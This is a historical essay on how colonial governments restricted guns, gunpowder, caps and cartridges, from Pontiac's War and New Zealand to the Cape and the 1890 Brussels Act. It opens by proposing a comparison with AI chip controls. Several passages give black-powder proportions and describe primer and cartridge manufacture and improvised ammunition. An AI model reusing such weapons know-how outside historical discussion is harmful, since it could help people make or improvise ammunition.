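# Colonial control of gunpowder, ammunition and arms sales, and the comparison with AI chips

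## What did a gun need to keep firing, and who could supply it?

Colonial governments used licences, bans and treaties to limit the guns, gunpowder and cartridges that reached the people they ruled or meant to conquer. The most ambitious measure was the Brussels Act, a treaty of 2 July 1890 that restricted the trade in slaves, firearms and spirits across a large zone of Africa. The governments assumed that restricting supplies would weaken armed resistance. A similar question now is whether restricting computer chips would limit the use of stolen AI models, which cannot run without them.

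By 1890 Africans already owned very large numbers of guns. White (1971), in *Firearms in Africa*, cites a claim that Birmingham gunmakers alone had shipped twenty million muskets to the continent, and his own rough extrapolation still comes to thirteen million. A ban on new sales did not remove those guns. A government could still hope to cut off the supplies needed to fire them, which depended heavily on the type of gun.

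Every firearm needs a projectile, a propellant to drive it and a way to ignite the propellant. All three changed form between 1850 and 1890. Legassick (1966), in *Firearms, Horses and Samorian Army Organization 1870–1898*, lists the main new features as rifling (spiral grooves that spin the bullet), the true cartridge, breech-loading and the magazine. The average army weapon had none of these in 1850 and all of them in 1890. As European armies re-equipped, dealers sold the discarded weapons abroad, so old and new types circulated together in Africa.

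### Four kinds of gun

The flintlock is a muzzle-loader, so the user pours loose powder down the barrel from the front and rams a projectile on top. When he pulls the trigger, a flint strikes steel and throws sparks into a pinch of priming powder, which lights the main charge. Each shot uses up powder, a projectile, some wadding and a little of the flint's edge.

Users could find or make most of that themselves. The Victorian explorer Francis Galton, in *The Art of Travel*, estimated that a practised workman with a hammer and a soft steel chisel took nearly a minute to make a gunflint. Almost anything hard could serve as a projectile. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak, 2025) describes muzzle-loaders charged with scraps of metal and nails, which caused dangerous wounds. Galton mentions people on Timor who fired stones when they ran out of bullets.

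Repairs were manageable too. Birmingham's craftsmen made every part of the cheap African musket by hand, and White points out that another craftsman could therefore mend it by hand in the field. In the 1880s, each of the larger villages of the Zigua, in what is now north-east Tanzania, had a blacksmith who could make replacement parts for a simple gun. But Pawełczak found only itinerant gunsmiths in much of the surrounding region, and some imported guns reportedly fell apart after four or five shots. Few Africans made whole guns, and White suggests this may be because they had no need to.

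A percussion muzzle-loader loads like a flintlock, but a percussion cap replaces the flint and priming powder. The cap is a small metal cup of explosive that sits over a hollow nipple. The hammer crushes it, and the flash runs down into the barrel. Soldiers in Europe valued caps because they worked in the rain, although percussion locks often failed in the humidity of East Africa. But each shot used up a manufactured cap. The traveller Richard Burton advised readers in 1870 to take a flintlock to the tropics. In the mid-1870s, dealers in Liège, Belgium, bought surplus French percussion muskets and converted them to flintlocks for African customers, who then didn't need caps to fire them.

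People found substitutes when they had to. Galton repeats a report in *The Times* that Spanish insurgents who ran short of caps in 1854 cut the heads off matches and stuck them into the nipples of their guns. This worked, but it required matches, which also had to be manufactured.

A breech-loader opens at the rear of the barrel. The kind that matters most here takes a metallic cartridge, a factory-made case that holds the bullet, powder and primer (the part that ignites the powder). When the firing pin strikes the primer, the powder burns and drives out the bullet, and the user then removes the empty case. The Canadian War Museum's *Small Arms Ammunition Brass Cartridge Case* (2014) describes such cartridges as essentially waterproof and easy to load. They also allowed much faster shooting. The Snider, which the British Army began to issue in 1866, fired eight or nine rounds a minute, while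 a muzzle-loader managed three or four at best, so a soldier could use up the ammunition he carried in half the time or less.

A magazine rifle adds a store of cartridges, normally five to ten, and a mechanism that pushes the next one into place when the user works the bolt. From the French Lebel of 1886 onwards, armies combined it with smokeless powder, which fired bullets faster and did not hide the firing line in smoke. Each shot still uses one cartridge, but the cartridge has to match the gun more closely and contains smokeless powder instead of black powder.

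| Gun | One shot consumes | Village smith | Local workshop | Factory or chemical works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flintlock | Loose powder, projectile, wad, wear on the flint | Shot, flints, simple lock parts | Coarse powder, whole locks | Nothing essential |
| Percussion muzzle-loader | Loose powder, projectile, wad, one cap | Shot, simple lock parts | Coarse powder, conversion to flintlock | Caps |
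| Breech-loader | One metallic cartridge | Lead bullets, minor repairs | Black powder, refilled cases, sometimes a copy of the rifle | New cases, reliable primers |
| Magazine rifle | One smokeless cartridge | Very little | Repairs, weak refills with black powder | Cases, primers, smokeless powder, precise replacement parts |

The divisions in the table are rough, because some workshops could do more than others. The Samorian state in the western Sudan, which fought the French until 1898, built its own firearms industry, but even there rifles were easier to make than ammunition.

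### Powder, primers and brass

Black powder is a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur. Charcoal is the main fuel. Saltpetre (potassium nitrate) supplies oxygen, so the mixture can burn inside a closed barrel, and sulphur helps it catch and burn quickly. The maker grinds the ingredients, mixes them thoroughly while damp, presses the paste and breaks it into grains. Purity, mixing and grain size determine how consistently the powder burns from one charge to the next.

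Gunpowder could be made without a factory. Galton thought good powder hard to make but saw "no skill required in making powder that will shoot and kill". By his account, many Africans burned their own charcoal, gathered saltpetre from salt pans and bought sulphur from trading caravans. Legassick's figures for the western Sudan are consistent with this. Powder there was seven parts saltpetre, two parts charcoal and one part sulphur, close to older European recipes, and only the sulphur was imported. One pound of imported sulphur was therefore enough for ten pounds of powder, which would have made the supply harder to stop at a customs post.

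It is less certain how common the craft was. White describes gunpowder as widely produced in Africa, while Pawełczak treats local production as exceptional in the east. Many gun owners bought trade powder, the low-grade gunpowder that merchants sold for muzzle-loaders. It worked well enough in large-bore muskets. Damp was a bigger problem than poor quality, and drying wet powder could be deadly. An explosion during one attempt killed about forty people, including Salia, the ruler of a Chagga chiefdom near Kilimanjaro.

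Primers were harder to make. A percussion cap or cartridge primer contains an explosive, usually mercury fulminate in this period, that goes off when struck. Making it required strong acids and some chemical knowledge. A knock or a spark could set the explosive off, and the maker had to put the same tiny dose into thousands of identical metal cups, because a primer with too little would misfire.

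A single early cartridge could require a lot of assembly. HBSA's *Boxer Cartridge*, a transcript of an article by a British artillery officer, describes the round for the Snider rifle. It had a coil of brass five thousandths of an inch thick, wrapped in paper and set in a double brass base-cup. An iron disc closed the end, and a copper chamber held the cap against a small brass anvil. A tuft of wool and a hollowed bullet sat above the powder, and the bullet had a clay plug in its base and a film of wax around it. Powder was a small part of the difficulty, since each round took only 70 grains and one pound would fill a hundred cartridges.

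Manufacturers later turned to solid-drawn cases, which had fewer pieces but needed heavier machinery. A US National Institute of Justice training course for firearms examiners describes the modern process. A press punches a disc from sheet brass and forms it into a shallow cup, and further presses stretch the cup into a tube in one to five stages. Longer cases may need heat treatment along the way to stop the metal becoming brittle. Another press flattens the closed end and forms the pocket for the primer. The walls must finish thin at the mouth, where they grip the bullet, and thick at the base, where they contain the pressure. Making tens of thousands of cases that sealed the breech, came out cleanly and did not burst was industrial work, although a smith could no doubt shape a brass tube that looked right. *Manufacturing Cartridges in the 19th Century* (2015), a blog post about the British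 maker Kynoch, reports several hundred machines in a single building at the company's Birmingham works.

Smokeless powder was harder still to make, because its main ingredient, nitrocellulose, comes from treating plant fibre with strong acids. Makers had to purify and stabilise it, or it decomposed in storage. A workshop could load black powder into a cartridge designed for smokeless powder, but the bullet was slower and the barrel got dirty.

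One way to do without new factory-made cartridges was to reuse an empty case by fitting a new primer and adding fresh powder and a bullet. Samori Ture, who founded the Samorian state, evidently kept cases for this purpose. When French troops captured his powder store at Tukoro, they found 70,000 cartridges, 80,000 cartridge cases, bullets and a large quantity of powder, according to the account Legassick follows.

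### Chokepoints and targets of control

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that few parties control and that users cannot easily replace or bypass. A flintlock, once bought, had hardly any. The cap became a chokepoint for percussion guns, as did the primer and brass case for breech-loaders. Smokeless powder added another, because it had to be made in a chemical works. Each improvement that made guns deadlier also made their owners more dependent on distant manufacturers, which helps to explain why the Brussels Act treated flintlocks more leniently than modern rifles.

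That dependence matters most for a captured gun, meaning one taken from an opponent in battle or by theft. Its new owner gets only the ammunition the previous owner was carrying, whereas a buyer has a supplier, at least for a while. Infantrymen of the First World War typically carried 150 rounds in their pouches, according to the Canadian War Museum, and would have drawn more from a supply line that was not available to whoever captured the rifle.

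Governments could restrict guns, ammunition or parts. Controls on guns limit new owners but work slowly, since a well-kept gun lasts for decades. Controls on ammunition affect guns that people already have, however they got them, and take effect as quickly as owners use up their supply. Controls on parts such as springs, firing pins and extractors fall in between. They disable guns only as parts break, and a competent smith can partly get around them. Modern rifles were harder to maintain than muskets, so controls on parts still had some effect.

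A workshop could sometimes alter a rifle to fire the cartridges it could get, which was much easier than making cartridges to fit the rifle. In India, the British authorities banned sporting rifles of .303 calibre, the army's own, for fear that rebels would buy them and fire army cartridges in them. Birmingham gunmakers petitioned against the ban in 1899, arguing that an ordinary Indian workman with a simple tool could alter a rifle of smaller calibre to take the .303 round. White suspects exaggeration, and the gunmakers had sales to protect. But the claim is not absurd, since Samori's stock included German Mausers that someone had modified to fire the French Gras cartridge.

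### How long could captured rifles fight?

In a hypothetical case, a force captures 1,000 breech-loading rifles with 250 rounds for each and fires 50 rounds per rifle in each battle. Without resupply, the ammunition lasts 250 ÷ 50 = 5 battles.

Now suppose that after each battle the force recovers and refills a fifth of the cases it has fired. Every 50 shots return 10 usable rounds, so a battle really costs 40. After five battles each rifle has 50 rounds left, enough for a sixth, and 10 remain after that. In general, a starting stock *S* with a refilled share *r* yields a total of

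*S* ÷ (1 − *r*) = 250 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 312.5 rounds per rifle,

or about 312. Refilling a fifth of the cases buys one more battle. At a half, the same stock would stretch to 500 rounds, so much depends on how many cases the men can pick up under fire and how many primers they can find.

The whole force fires 50,000 rounds in a battle. Refilling a fifth of them takes 10,000 primers but, at the Snider's charge, only 100 pounds of powder. Local makers might well supply the powder, but the primers are harder to get. For an army with access to a factory, by contrast, the entire captured stock of 250,000 rounds would have been a minor purchase, costing $11,000 at the $44 per thousand that the Canadian government paid in 1914.

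This calculation leaves out several factors, most of which shorten the fight. Men who have never used a breech-loader need practice, and 20 practice rounds each would leave too few for the sixth battle. Damp spoils powder, and badly made primers misfire. Cases also weaken with each refilling and may split or jam in the breech. But a force can ration its fire, keep its best rifles for its best shots, capture more cartridges, or share out the ammunition of broken rifles among those that still work. Fifty rounds a battle is also an assumption. At 25, the original stock lasts ten battles without refilling, though the men give up much of the rapid fire that made the rifles worth having.

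## How did settler colonies restrict guns and powder before 1890, and did it work?

Colonial governments tried to keep guns and powder from indigenous people long before the Brussels Act. The Dutch East India Company, which founded the Cape Colony in the seventeenth century, banned Boers (settlers of mainly Dutch descent) who moved inland from selling guns to Africans. The British kept these rules when they took over the Cape in 1795. In *Guns, Race, and Power in Colonial South Africa*, Storey considers the rules ineffectual.

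By the 1870s many British colonies had laws of this kind. In 1875 the Colonial Office compiled them in *Export of Arms*, a confidential survey of colonies from Jamaica to Tasmania. The colonies combined the same few measures in different ways, and these measures reappear in the Indian Arms Act and in Zanzibar's ban on powder.

### The legal tools

The Boer republics of the South African interior banned Africans from owning guns. Other governments more often allowed the trade but licensed the dealers, who could lose their licences. In Labuan, an island colony off Borneo, an 1866 law restricted the powder and arms trade to licensed dealers, in the hope of keeping ammunition from the pirates of Sulu. The Cape also required a magistrate's permission for every sale. In Natal, with a few exceptions, only the governor could import powder by sea, and owners had to keep it in government depots.

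From 1847, New Zealand required a licence to move more than two pounds of gunpowder from one part of the colony to another. Two pounds would have filled about 200 cartridges for the later Snider rifle, so a hunter could carry plenty without a licence, but supplying a war party that way would have taken many trips.

An exporter could declare a harmless destination and then sail somewhere else, so several colonies required a bond. The exporter promised to pay a fixed sum unless he later proved that he had landed the goods where he said he would. According to the Colonial Office survey, the sum at Lagos was double the value of the goods, and two other people had to guarantee it.

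Bonds could still fail, because someone could land guns at a friendly port, collect the certificate and then ship the guns on to a hostile port. In 1856 this worried the government of South Australia enough that it banned such exports by proclamation, apparently without legal authority.

British law let the Crown ban arms exports in general but not exports to one named place, so ministers banned all arms exports and then allowed approved shipments under bond. The customs service preferred this arrangement because, if only certain ports were off limits, a ship could clear for any other port and nobody could be sure that it went there.

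Confiscation was usually limited to smuggled goods and sometimes the ship that carried them. The Cape went much further in 1878 and took guns from people who already owned them.

### North America: Amherst and Pontiac's War

In colonial America the supply of powder mattered more than the supply of guns. Bunk, a website on American history, notes that most gun owners had only one gun in their adult lives but had to keep buying powder. For much of the eighteenth century, Native nations could get powder from both the British and the French through trade and diplomacy, so if one power withheld it, they could turn to the other. *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2020) describes European gifts as partly a tribute for permission to occupy Native land.

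That changed when Britain conquered Canada in 1760. British troops took over the French forts, where much of the trade took place. From 1761 their commander-in-chief, General Jeffrey Amherst, stopped the gifts and restricted sales of guns, powder and ammunition. He reasoned that nations without stockpiles would be less likely to fight.

The policy helped to start a war. Our American Revolution's *Pontiac's Rebellion* links it to an existing fear that, after the French withdrawal, nothing was left to check British expansion. There were other grievances, including the Lenape's earlier loss of land further east and the British refusal to give up forts such as Fort Pitt. Religious leaders were also preaching resistance to Europeans.

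In 1763 a broad alliance attacked the forts and frontier settlements in Pontiac's War, named after one of its leaders, an Ottawa. The attackers captured several smaller posts, presumably with the powder in them. According to American Heritage's *Pontiac's War*, they killed or captured about two thousand colonists but could not take the three strongest forts.

Amherst's cut-off was never complete. French officers held posts in the Illinois Country until 1765, and French merchants kept trading west of the Mississippi, on land that had passed to Spain. Private British traders also had little to gain from a ban on goods their customers badly wanted. But the defeat of France had removed a major supplier, as a Lumen Learning history course points out, and the remaining sources were probably a poor substitute.

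It is hard to tell whether scarce powder shortened the war. Mount Vernon's *Pontiac's Rebellion* describes a stalemate after two years of intense fighting. The British government recalled Amherst in disgrace. His successor followed the advice of Sir William Johnson, the superintendent for Indian affairs in the north, who thought diplomacy was cheaper than war. Johnson gave presents generously and secured several peace treaties between 1764 and 1766. A lack of powder may have made some nations more willing to sign, but by then Britain had abandoned the policy that caused the shortage.

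### New Zealand: whalers, merchants and percussion caps

New Zealand's arms laws began in 1845, when some Māori in the north were fighting the Crown. The Arms Importation Ordinance of 13 December 1845 allowed the lieutenant-governor, George Grey, to ban or regulate arms imports and sales throughout the colony or in any district. Offenders could be fined up to £500, and informers could receive up to half of the fine. A convicted ship's master could also lose his vessel, which could be a canoe. The *Arms Act 1846*, which contained the two-pound limit on moving powder, also required a licence to make or repair a gun. If officials had been able to enforce the licensing rule, old muskets would gradually have gone out of use.

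The New Zealand government could not stop ships from landing arms on its coast. In February 1857 Edward Stafford, the head of the government, reported that about a hundred American whaling ships visited each year. They could sell arms to Māori almost without risk, because the Royal Navy no longer stationed any ships there. Someone had just landed a considerable quantity of arms and ammunition within a few miles of Auckland. Stafford worried that Māori who watched this happen would lose respect for the law in general.

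The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Papers Relative to the Supply of Ammunition to Rebel Natives* (1865) includes letters from the customs officer at Russell, in the Bay of Islands, that describe how the sales worked. Māori crews in whaleboats followed the ships out of harbour, waited for the pilot to leave and bought what they could afford. One ship, the *E. Corning*, reportedly sold them eight kegs of powder and 25 muskets in May 1857. The officer had two men and a boat, and felt unable to challenge armed crews. He thought an armed cutter would stop the trade. He recalled that in earlier years, when a government vessel was there for the season, Māori had seldom tried to buy from the ships. When the *E. Corning* came back in 1860, a magistrate fined its master £100.

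The same officer had heard of Māori paying £7 for 56 pounds of powder, or half a crown a pound, which he called exorbitant. So the law may have raised the price of powder even where it failed to keep powder out.

Settlers also smuggled powder and lead. R. G. Hawes, who ran a trading store at Tauranga in the 1850s, described how merchants rolled casks through the streets of Auckland in daylight. They had declared the casks empty, but each held six or ten kegs of powder. Lead was shipped as window sash weights to places where people were building only reed houses. An official once fined the traders £100 over two kegs and two guns, but according to Hawes the deliveries continued. The collector of customs at Auckland dismissed the story as slander and blamed the Americans. Hawes was writing from memory, but he named the firms and several Māori witnesses.

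On 25 June 1857 the governor, Thomas Gore Browne, relaxed the rules. Under his *Arms Importation Proclamation*, a dealer could pay £2 a year for a general licence to sell powder, shot and percussion caps. Guns still needed a separate licence for each transaction. Every quarter the dealer had to list his sales, with each buyer's name and the quantity, on a form printed with the proclamation.

The reasoning appears in a letter among the papers of Donald McLean, a senior official, on Papers Past, the national online archive. According to the letter, the Māori least friendly to the government already had guns while its friends had none, smuggling was immense, and prosecutions had failed.

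It is unclear how many guns Māori bought as a result. According to the same letter, dealers in Wellington Province had sold only 43 under licence since 1857. But the Nelson Evening Mail's *N.Z. in the Late 'Fifties* (1928) quotes a settler who claimed in 1859 that Māori had bought several thousand within six months. He wanted them disarmed, so he had reason to exaggerate. Still, the figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers only licensed sales in one province, while the second covers the whole colony and includes guns that dealers hid from the government. The letter-writer was sure that illegal sales were large.

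The war that broke out in Taranaki in March 1860 began with a dispute over land, though the Nelson newspaper listed the relaxation among its main causes. Māori had been buying guns from the whalers even before the relaxation.

The government tightened its rules again. On 22 March a magistrate in Wellington told dealers not to sell powder, shot or caps to Māori without his special permission, because he had heard that buyers were sending supplies to the fighting. Four days later Browne's *Governor's Proclamation on Arms*, published in the New Zealand Gazette, required a licence for every import and sale. But in December he let a trader, F. E. Maning, deliver 2,943 pounds of powder and 500 boxes of caps to the Māori who had ordered them, according to a letter in the New Zealand Railways Magazine's *The Gunpowder Merchant* (1933). Presumably officials considered these customers friendly.

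In July 1863, the month British troops invaded the Waikato, Grey, who was governor again, issued a much longer list of controlled goods. It covered flints, percussion caps, saltpetre, lead, zinc and copper, as well as hay-forks, scythes and marbles. Three weeks later the government limited the rules on tools and iron to districts where Māori were at war with it.

The New Zealander's article *Maori Percussion Caps!*, which another newspaper reprinted that October, described Māori firing marbles and wooden plugs instead of bullets, buying copper coins to turn into shot, and making their own gunpowder. Percussion caps were reportedly very scarce. Some people put match heads into used caps, much as Galton's Spanish insurgents had done, and others filled the small brass eyelets from laced boots. The journalists watched a test and found an eyelet still intact after three shots.

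The following year about 300 Māori defended a fortified position at Ōrākau against nearly 1,500 British troops. NZHistory's *Orakau* describes them as short of water, food and ammunition, and firing peach stones and fragments of metal and wood. The siege would have caused a shortage even without the arms laws, so the report about caps is better evidence that the controls had some effect, even though it comes from a settler newspaper and is partly hearsay. Caps were also the chokepoint for percussion guns, so they were likely to run short first.

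The fighting continued until 1872 despite the shortage, and the men who surrendered handed in few guns. By the end of November 1864, 578 men had surrendered with 165 guns, or about two guns for every seven men, according to the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Return of Arms Surrendered by Natives*. Some may never have owned a gun, and others had an obvious motive to hide one.

### Southern Africa: from licences to disarmament

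The Cape had what the Colonial Office survey called "a most stringent body of law" to keep arms from Africans on either side of its borders. Traders who crossed the frontier needed a magistrate's permission for sales, and had to list the munitions they took and account for anything missing on their return. Natal's rules were stricter, and from 1859 Africans there also had to register their guns. The Cape's governor could also use his powers against white governments. During the 1865–68 war between the Orange Free State, a Boer republic, and the Basotho, he stopped supplies to the Free State because he thought its behaviour was unfriendly.

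Munitions were far more available in the Cape than the survey concluded. It described them as "extremely limited at any time", but second-hand muzzle-loaders had become cheap, and Africans who went to work on Cape farms or at the Kimberley diamond diggings earned the cash to buy them. By 1880 about half the men in Basutoland, which the Cape governed, owned a gun.

More guns came through Portuguese territory. In 1875 the Cape's governor, Sir Henry Barkly, held up a large shipment of ammunition for Mozambique because Natal feared that Zulus would get it. He released it once the shipping agents signed a bond to bring back a certificate from the authorities there. This protected Natal only if Portuguese officials wanted to stop the ammunition from going further. *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa* (Miers, 1971) reports that in 1890 the gunmakers of Liège had 300,000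 to 400,000 outdated guns, at about four shillings each, that they could sell only in Africa. They sent mainly percussion guns to Delagoa Bay, a Portuguese harbour near Zululand and the Transvaal.

Some British officials did not want to stop the gun trade because it brought in revenue, helped attract African workers, and could secure alliances with friendly rulers. Miers mentions an application from the late 1880s for 8,000 guns, enough to arm all the people of Khama, a ruler in what is now Botswana who was friendly to the British. Traders also argued against restrictions, and Miers points out that high profits gave them every incentive to do so. Enforcement was uneven. Much of her evidence for the 1870s comes from Guy Dawnay, a British sportsman who was still bitter in 1888 about regulations that officials had imposed on him but not on others.

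In 1878 the Cape went beyond controlling sales with its Peace Preservation Act, which let the governor proclaim districts where nobody could have or carry arms or ammunition without a licence. According to Hansard, Britain's parliamentary record, the Act exempted soldiers, magistrates and some other officials, and anyone enrolled in a colonial or volunteer force. This made it easy to disarm Africans while leaving settlers armed, which Storey argues was the intention.

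The Cape's prime minister, Gordon Sprigg, decided to apply the Act to Basutoland, now Lesotho. The Basotho had at least appeared loyal the year before, when the Cape put down a rebellion by the chief Moorosi. In February 1880 Lord Kimberley, who had overseen Basutoland's annexation to the Cape in 1871, warned the House of Lords that disarming loyal and disloyal people alike would create disorder. The Cape's senior official in the territory, Charles Griffith, thought the policy foolish. The missionary Casalis, in *Eugene Casalis to Frederick Chesson, 13 January 1880*, expected a good deal of discontent but not a war. Sprigg blamed the opposition on "a few white agitators, principally traders", in a letter that Christie's *The Basutoland Rebellion (The Gun War), 1880-81* reproduces.

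In April 1880 the Cape government ordered the Basotho to hand in their guns and offered compensation only to those who met the deadline. Most owners had paid £10 for a gun, and many guns were worth £25, but Eldredge argues in *Power in Colonial Africa* that the Basotho wanted to keep them mainly to protect their land and freedom. The Cape was also planning to double the hut tax and sell the fertile Quthing district to white farmers. In her view, the Basotho considered the threat to their land much more serious than the order to disarm, so the order set off a war that had deeper causes.

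Only a minority obeyed the policy. By July, those who had refused were attacking those who complied and seizing their land and property, so the policy first hurt the government's own supporters. Cape troops rode in on 13 September. In October, the Basotho ambushed a column at Qalabani and killed or wounded 39 soldiers, according to *The Gun War 1880-1881*.

The Cape never defeated the Basotho rebels in open battle. In April 1881 the British governor, Sir Hercules Robinson, arbitrated a settlement with new terms on gun ownership, compensation for the loyal Basotho and a fine for the rebels. According to *General Gordon in Basutoland*, the settlement failed because the Cape could not restore its authority without the former rebel chiefs, who were the most influential men in the country. The Cape government cancelled the settlement in April 1882, after spending more than £2 million on the war.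 Two years later Britain took over Basutoland from the Cape.

The Act had more effect elsewhere. Many Africans surrendered their guns, and Storey calls disarmament in South Africa as a whole "a patchy success".

### Suppliers and borders

Amherst came closest to controlling the whole supply, at least east of the Mississippi. His restrictions therefore harmed people who had few other sources, and gave them a reason to fight while they still had powder. He could limit what traders sold at his forts, but he had no border his troops could close.

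New Zealand had the best chance of closing its border, since all imports came by sea. In 1857 it had no warships and too many sellers to control. During the wars it had a naval presence, and neighbouring colonies helped by banning arms exports, Victoria and Tasmania in April 1860 and South Australia in 1863. The naval presence and the bans probably explain why Māori ran short of percussion caps in the 1860s, when a few years earlier they could buy powder and muskets straight from the ships.

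Southern Africa had plenty of suppliers and long land frontiers, so even a strict colony could do little about guns that entered through someone else's port. Governors of Malta had met the same problem when they several times banned exports of powder they thought was bound for insurgents in Italy or North Africa. One of them, Sir Charles van Straubenzee, observed that this only moved the trade to Marseilles and Syria. By 1890 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had come to favour limits on modern weapons in Africa. But he thought a complete ban on the arms trade would work only if it covered the entire continent, which he considered impossible.

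## What did the Brussels Act forbid, and how was it meant to work?

A revolt in East Africa gave Salisbury his opportunity to restrict modern weapons. The mainland coast belonged to the Sultan of Zanzibar, but the German East Africa Company had been expanding there for three years. In August 1888 people along the coast rose against the company, according to the encyclopedia article *Blockade of Zanzibar*. By early November they had driven the Germans from their stations along some 400 miles of coast. Hansard's *HL Deb 06 November 1888* records Lord Harrowby telling the House of Lords that a chief had assured the English they had nothing to fear, because his people objected only to rough treatment by the Germans. Salisbury blamed both the slave traders' growing influence and "very grave errors" by the German company.

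Germany asked Britain to help it close the coast to arms imports and slave exports. Salisbury told the Lords that if Germany closed only its own stretch, the traffic would move to the neighbouring British stretch, much as Malta's powder trade had moved to Marseilles. He also wanted the right to search ships under the French flag, which France had refused Britain for years. Slave traders could get French papers for their dhows (Arab sailing vessels) fairly easily in Madagascar and the Comoro Islands, and British warships could not then search them. France now accepted that a blockade gave the right to search every ship, whatever its flag. Portugal did not join the blockade, but according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 December 1888*, it promised to stop arms and slaves on part of the Mozambique coast.

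The German and British squadron commanders jointly declared the blockade that November, and it continued into 1889. Its legal basis was awkward because nobody was at war. One peer pointed out that Britain had treaties allowing it to search suspected slave ships but, as far as he knew, none allowing it to search foreign ships for arms. Salisbury replied (Hansard, *HL Deb 20 November 1888*) that a sovereign could blockade a rebellious part of his own dominions, and that Britain and Germany were acting as the Sultan's allies.

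The blockade led fairly directly to the treaty. *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm, 2021) traces the international scheme to a German government draft, written against the background of the events in East Africa, and the Brussels conference later adopted much of that draft. Brahm says German officials were trying to balance security against commerce, and both concerns are clear in the final rules.

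### Slavery and security

Seventeen powers sent delegates to the conference, which opened on 18 November 1889 and lasted more than seven months. The Belgian government explained the resulting Act to its parliament in a memorandum of February 1891, the Chambre des Représentants' *Approbation de l'Acte général de la Conférence de Bruxelles*. The memorandum presented the Act as atonement for Europe's part in the slave trade and as help for at least 125 million Africans. It said eyewitnesses all agreed that guns and ammunition were the slave hunters' most harmful tools.

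Salisbury had made a similar case in public. He told the Lords that the slave traders' victims had no guns and no money to buy them, so keeping "new and deadly arms" from the raiders could only help. His critic argued that the blockade would do harm, because the raiders were already armed and a ban on imports would leave the coastal peoples unable to defend themselves. Miers reports in *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa* that Salisbury had some sympathy with this view at one time, thinking that restrictions would leave Africans unprotected against slave raiders and concession hunters.

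Miers also found a different motive in the British records. Salisbury had decided to limit the trade in modern rifles to stop the Arabs of East Africa from arming against the Europeans. She writes that Germany mainly wanted to deny arms to the rebels in its own protectorate. The title of a German government file on the blockade, in the German Federal Archives, gives the blockade's purpose as suppressing the unrest and restoring the Sultan's power, and does not mention slaves. Cooper's *Arms Trade Treaties and the Lessons of History* quotes a British official who worried about colonising a continent where most people would probably own "first-class breech-loading rifles".

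The security and anti-slavery aims overlapped, since some of the men who fought the Germans also dealt in slaves. The powers may have been sincere about slavery even if they also had a security motive. But that motive helps explain the rules they chose, particularly why they let some guns through.

The Act treated arms control as part of a plan for occupying Africa. Article I lists seven means of fighting the slave trade in the interior, in the official English text that The London Gazette printed in May 1892. The first six include colonial administration, fortified stations, railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and military columns. The seventh is restricting imports of firearms, "at least of modern pattern", and of ammunition. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the Act gave European states a legal justification for colonial rule and sometimes obliged them to extend it.

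### The seven arms articles

The Act had a hundred articles, and Articles VIII to XIV dealt with arms. The delegates signed it on 2 July 1890, and it came into force on 31 August 1891, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade*. The Netherlands held out until 30 December 1890 over a separate declaration on import duties.

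**Article VIII** prohibited the import of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", and of powder, balls and cartridges into a defined zone. The zone ran from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, a distance of about 4,700 kilometres, and from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. It included islands up to 100 nautical miles from the shore, which covered Zanzibar but not Madagascar. The ban applied only as far as the state of the powers' frontiers permitted, and was subject to the exceptions in the next article.

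Article IX contained most of the working rules. An importer had to deposit all firearms in a public warehouse under government control, at his own cost and risk, and needed official permission to take out guns or ammunition. Officials had to refuse permission for arms of precision, a term that covered rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, and for their cartridges, caps and other ammunition. They also had to refuse it for guns in "detached pieces", so a trader could not evade the rule by importing a rifle as parts.

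The Act made three exceptions to its ban on modern weapons. Governments could arm their own forces and organise their own defence. They could also let an individual have a gun if he gave sufficient guarantees that he would not pass it or its ammunition to anyone else. Travellers could have one if their government declared that it was only for personal defence. Officials had to register and mark each gun they released to an individual, and give him a licence showing his name and the stamp on the gun. The licence lasted five years and was renewable, but officials could revoke it if he abused it.

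The rules for ordinary trade were much looser. A dealer could withdraw smoothbore flintlocks and common gunpowder for sale, but only in areas chosen by the authorities, who had to exclude any region where the slave trade was active. Every six months he had to report where the guns and powder had gone and how much he still had. At seaports, governments could allow private warehouses for these goods.

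The remaining articles, which the U.S. Statutes at Large's *General Act* also prints, dealt mostly with relations between the powers. **Article X** told governments to stop arms from crossing their inland frontiers or reaching slave-trading regions. But a power that held the coast could not refuse passage to arms bound for another member's inland territory if that member had no usable sea access of its own. The inland power had to certify that the arms were not for sale and were meant for its officials, troops guarding mission or trading stations, or people it named. If unrest inland made a shipment dangerous, the coastal power could delay it.

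Under Article XI the powers promised to tell each other about the arms traffic, the permits they had granted and the measures they were taking against smuggling. Sharing this information could help because a consignment that left one colony legally might be contraband in the next. Later articles set up an office for these exchanges, attached to the foreign ministry in Brussels (The Gazette gives the French text).

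**Article XII** required each power to pass, or at least propose, laws to punish offenders and their accomplices with fines or prison, and to confiscate the goods. **Article XIII** required powers whose African territory bordered the zone to keep firearms, or at least improved guns and cartridges, from crossing into it by land. **Article XIV** kept the rules in force for twelve years, and then for two years at a time unless a member gave notice to end them or asked for a revision.

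### Why flintlocks were exempt

The powers drew the legal line between flintlocks and all more advanced guns. Miers notes that the French text counted percussion guns as arms of precision, although a smoothbore percussion musket was no more accurate than a flintlock. The distinction was practical because a customs officer could check a gun by looking at its lock and down its barrel, but gunsmiths could easily get around it. The Liège workshops were already converting percussion muskets to flintlocks, which could now turn a prohibited gun into a permitted one.

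The exemption for flintlocks would be hard to explain if the only aim had been to stop slave raids. Raiders had used muskets for generations, and a man with a flintlock could still terrorise a village that had no guns. The conference tried to address this by banning all arms sales in slave-trading districts. But flintlocks sold elsewhere could be carried into those districts, and they had no official mark to trace them by.

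The exemption makes more sense as a way to preserve a gap in weapon quality. European troops were changing to magazine rifles in these years. A flintlock fired more slowly and had a shorter range than even an old breech-loader, but it could still be dangerous. In 1868 hidden gunmen in a creek on the lower Congo wounded six members of a British naval party with iron slugs. The gunmen had mangrove cover and a narrow channel, though, and colonial officers had far more reason to fear rifles in open country.

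The rules on ammunition served the same purpose. The Act barred ordinary sales of cartridges and caps, which modern guns depended on, but allowed trade powder, which was useless in a breech-loader on its own. In principle, the Act could gradually disable rifles that people already owned while leaving muskets in use.

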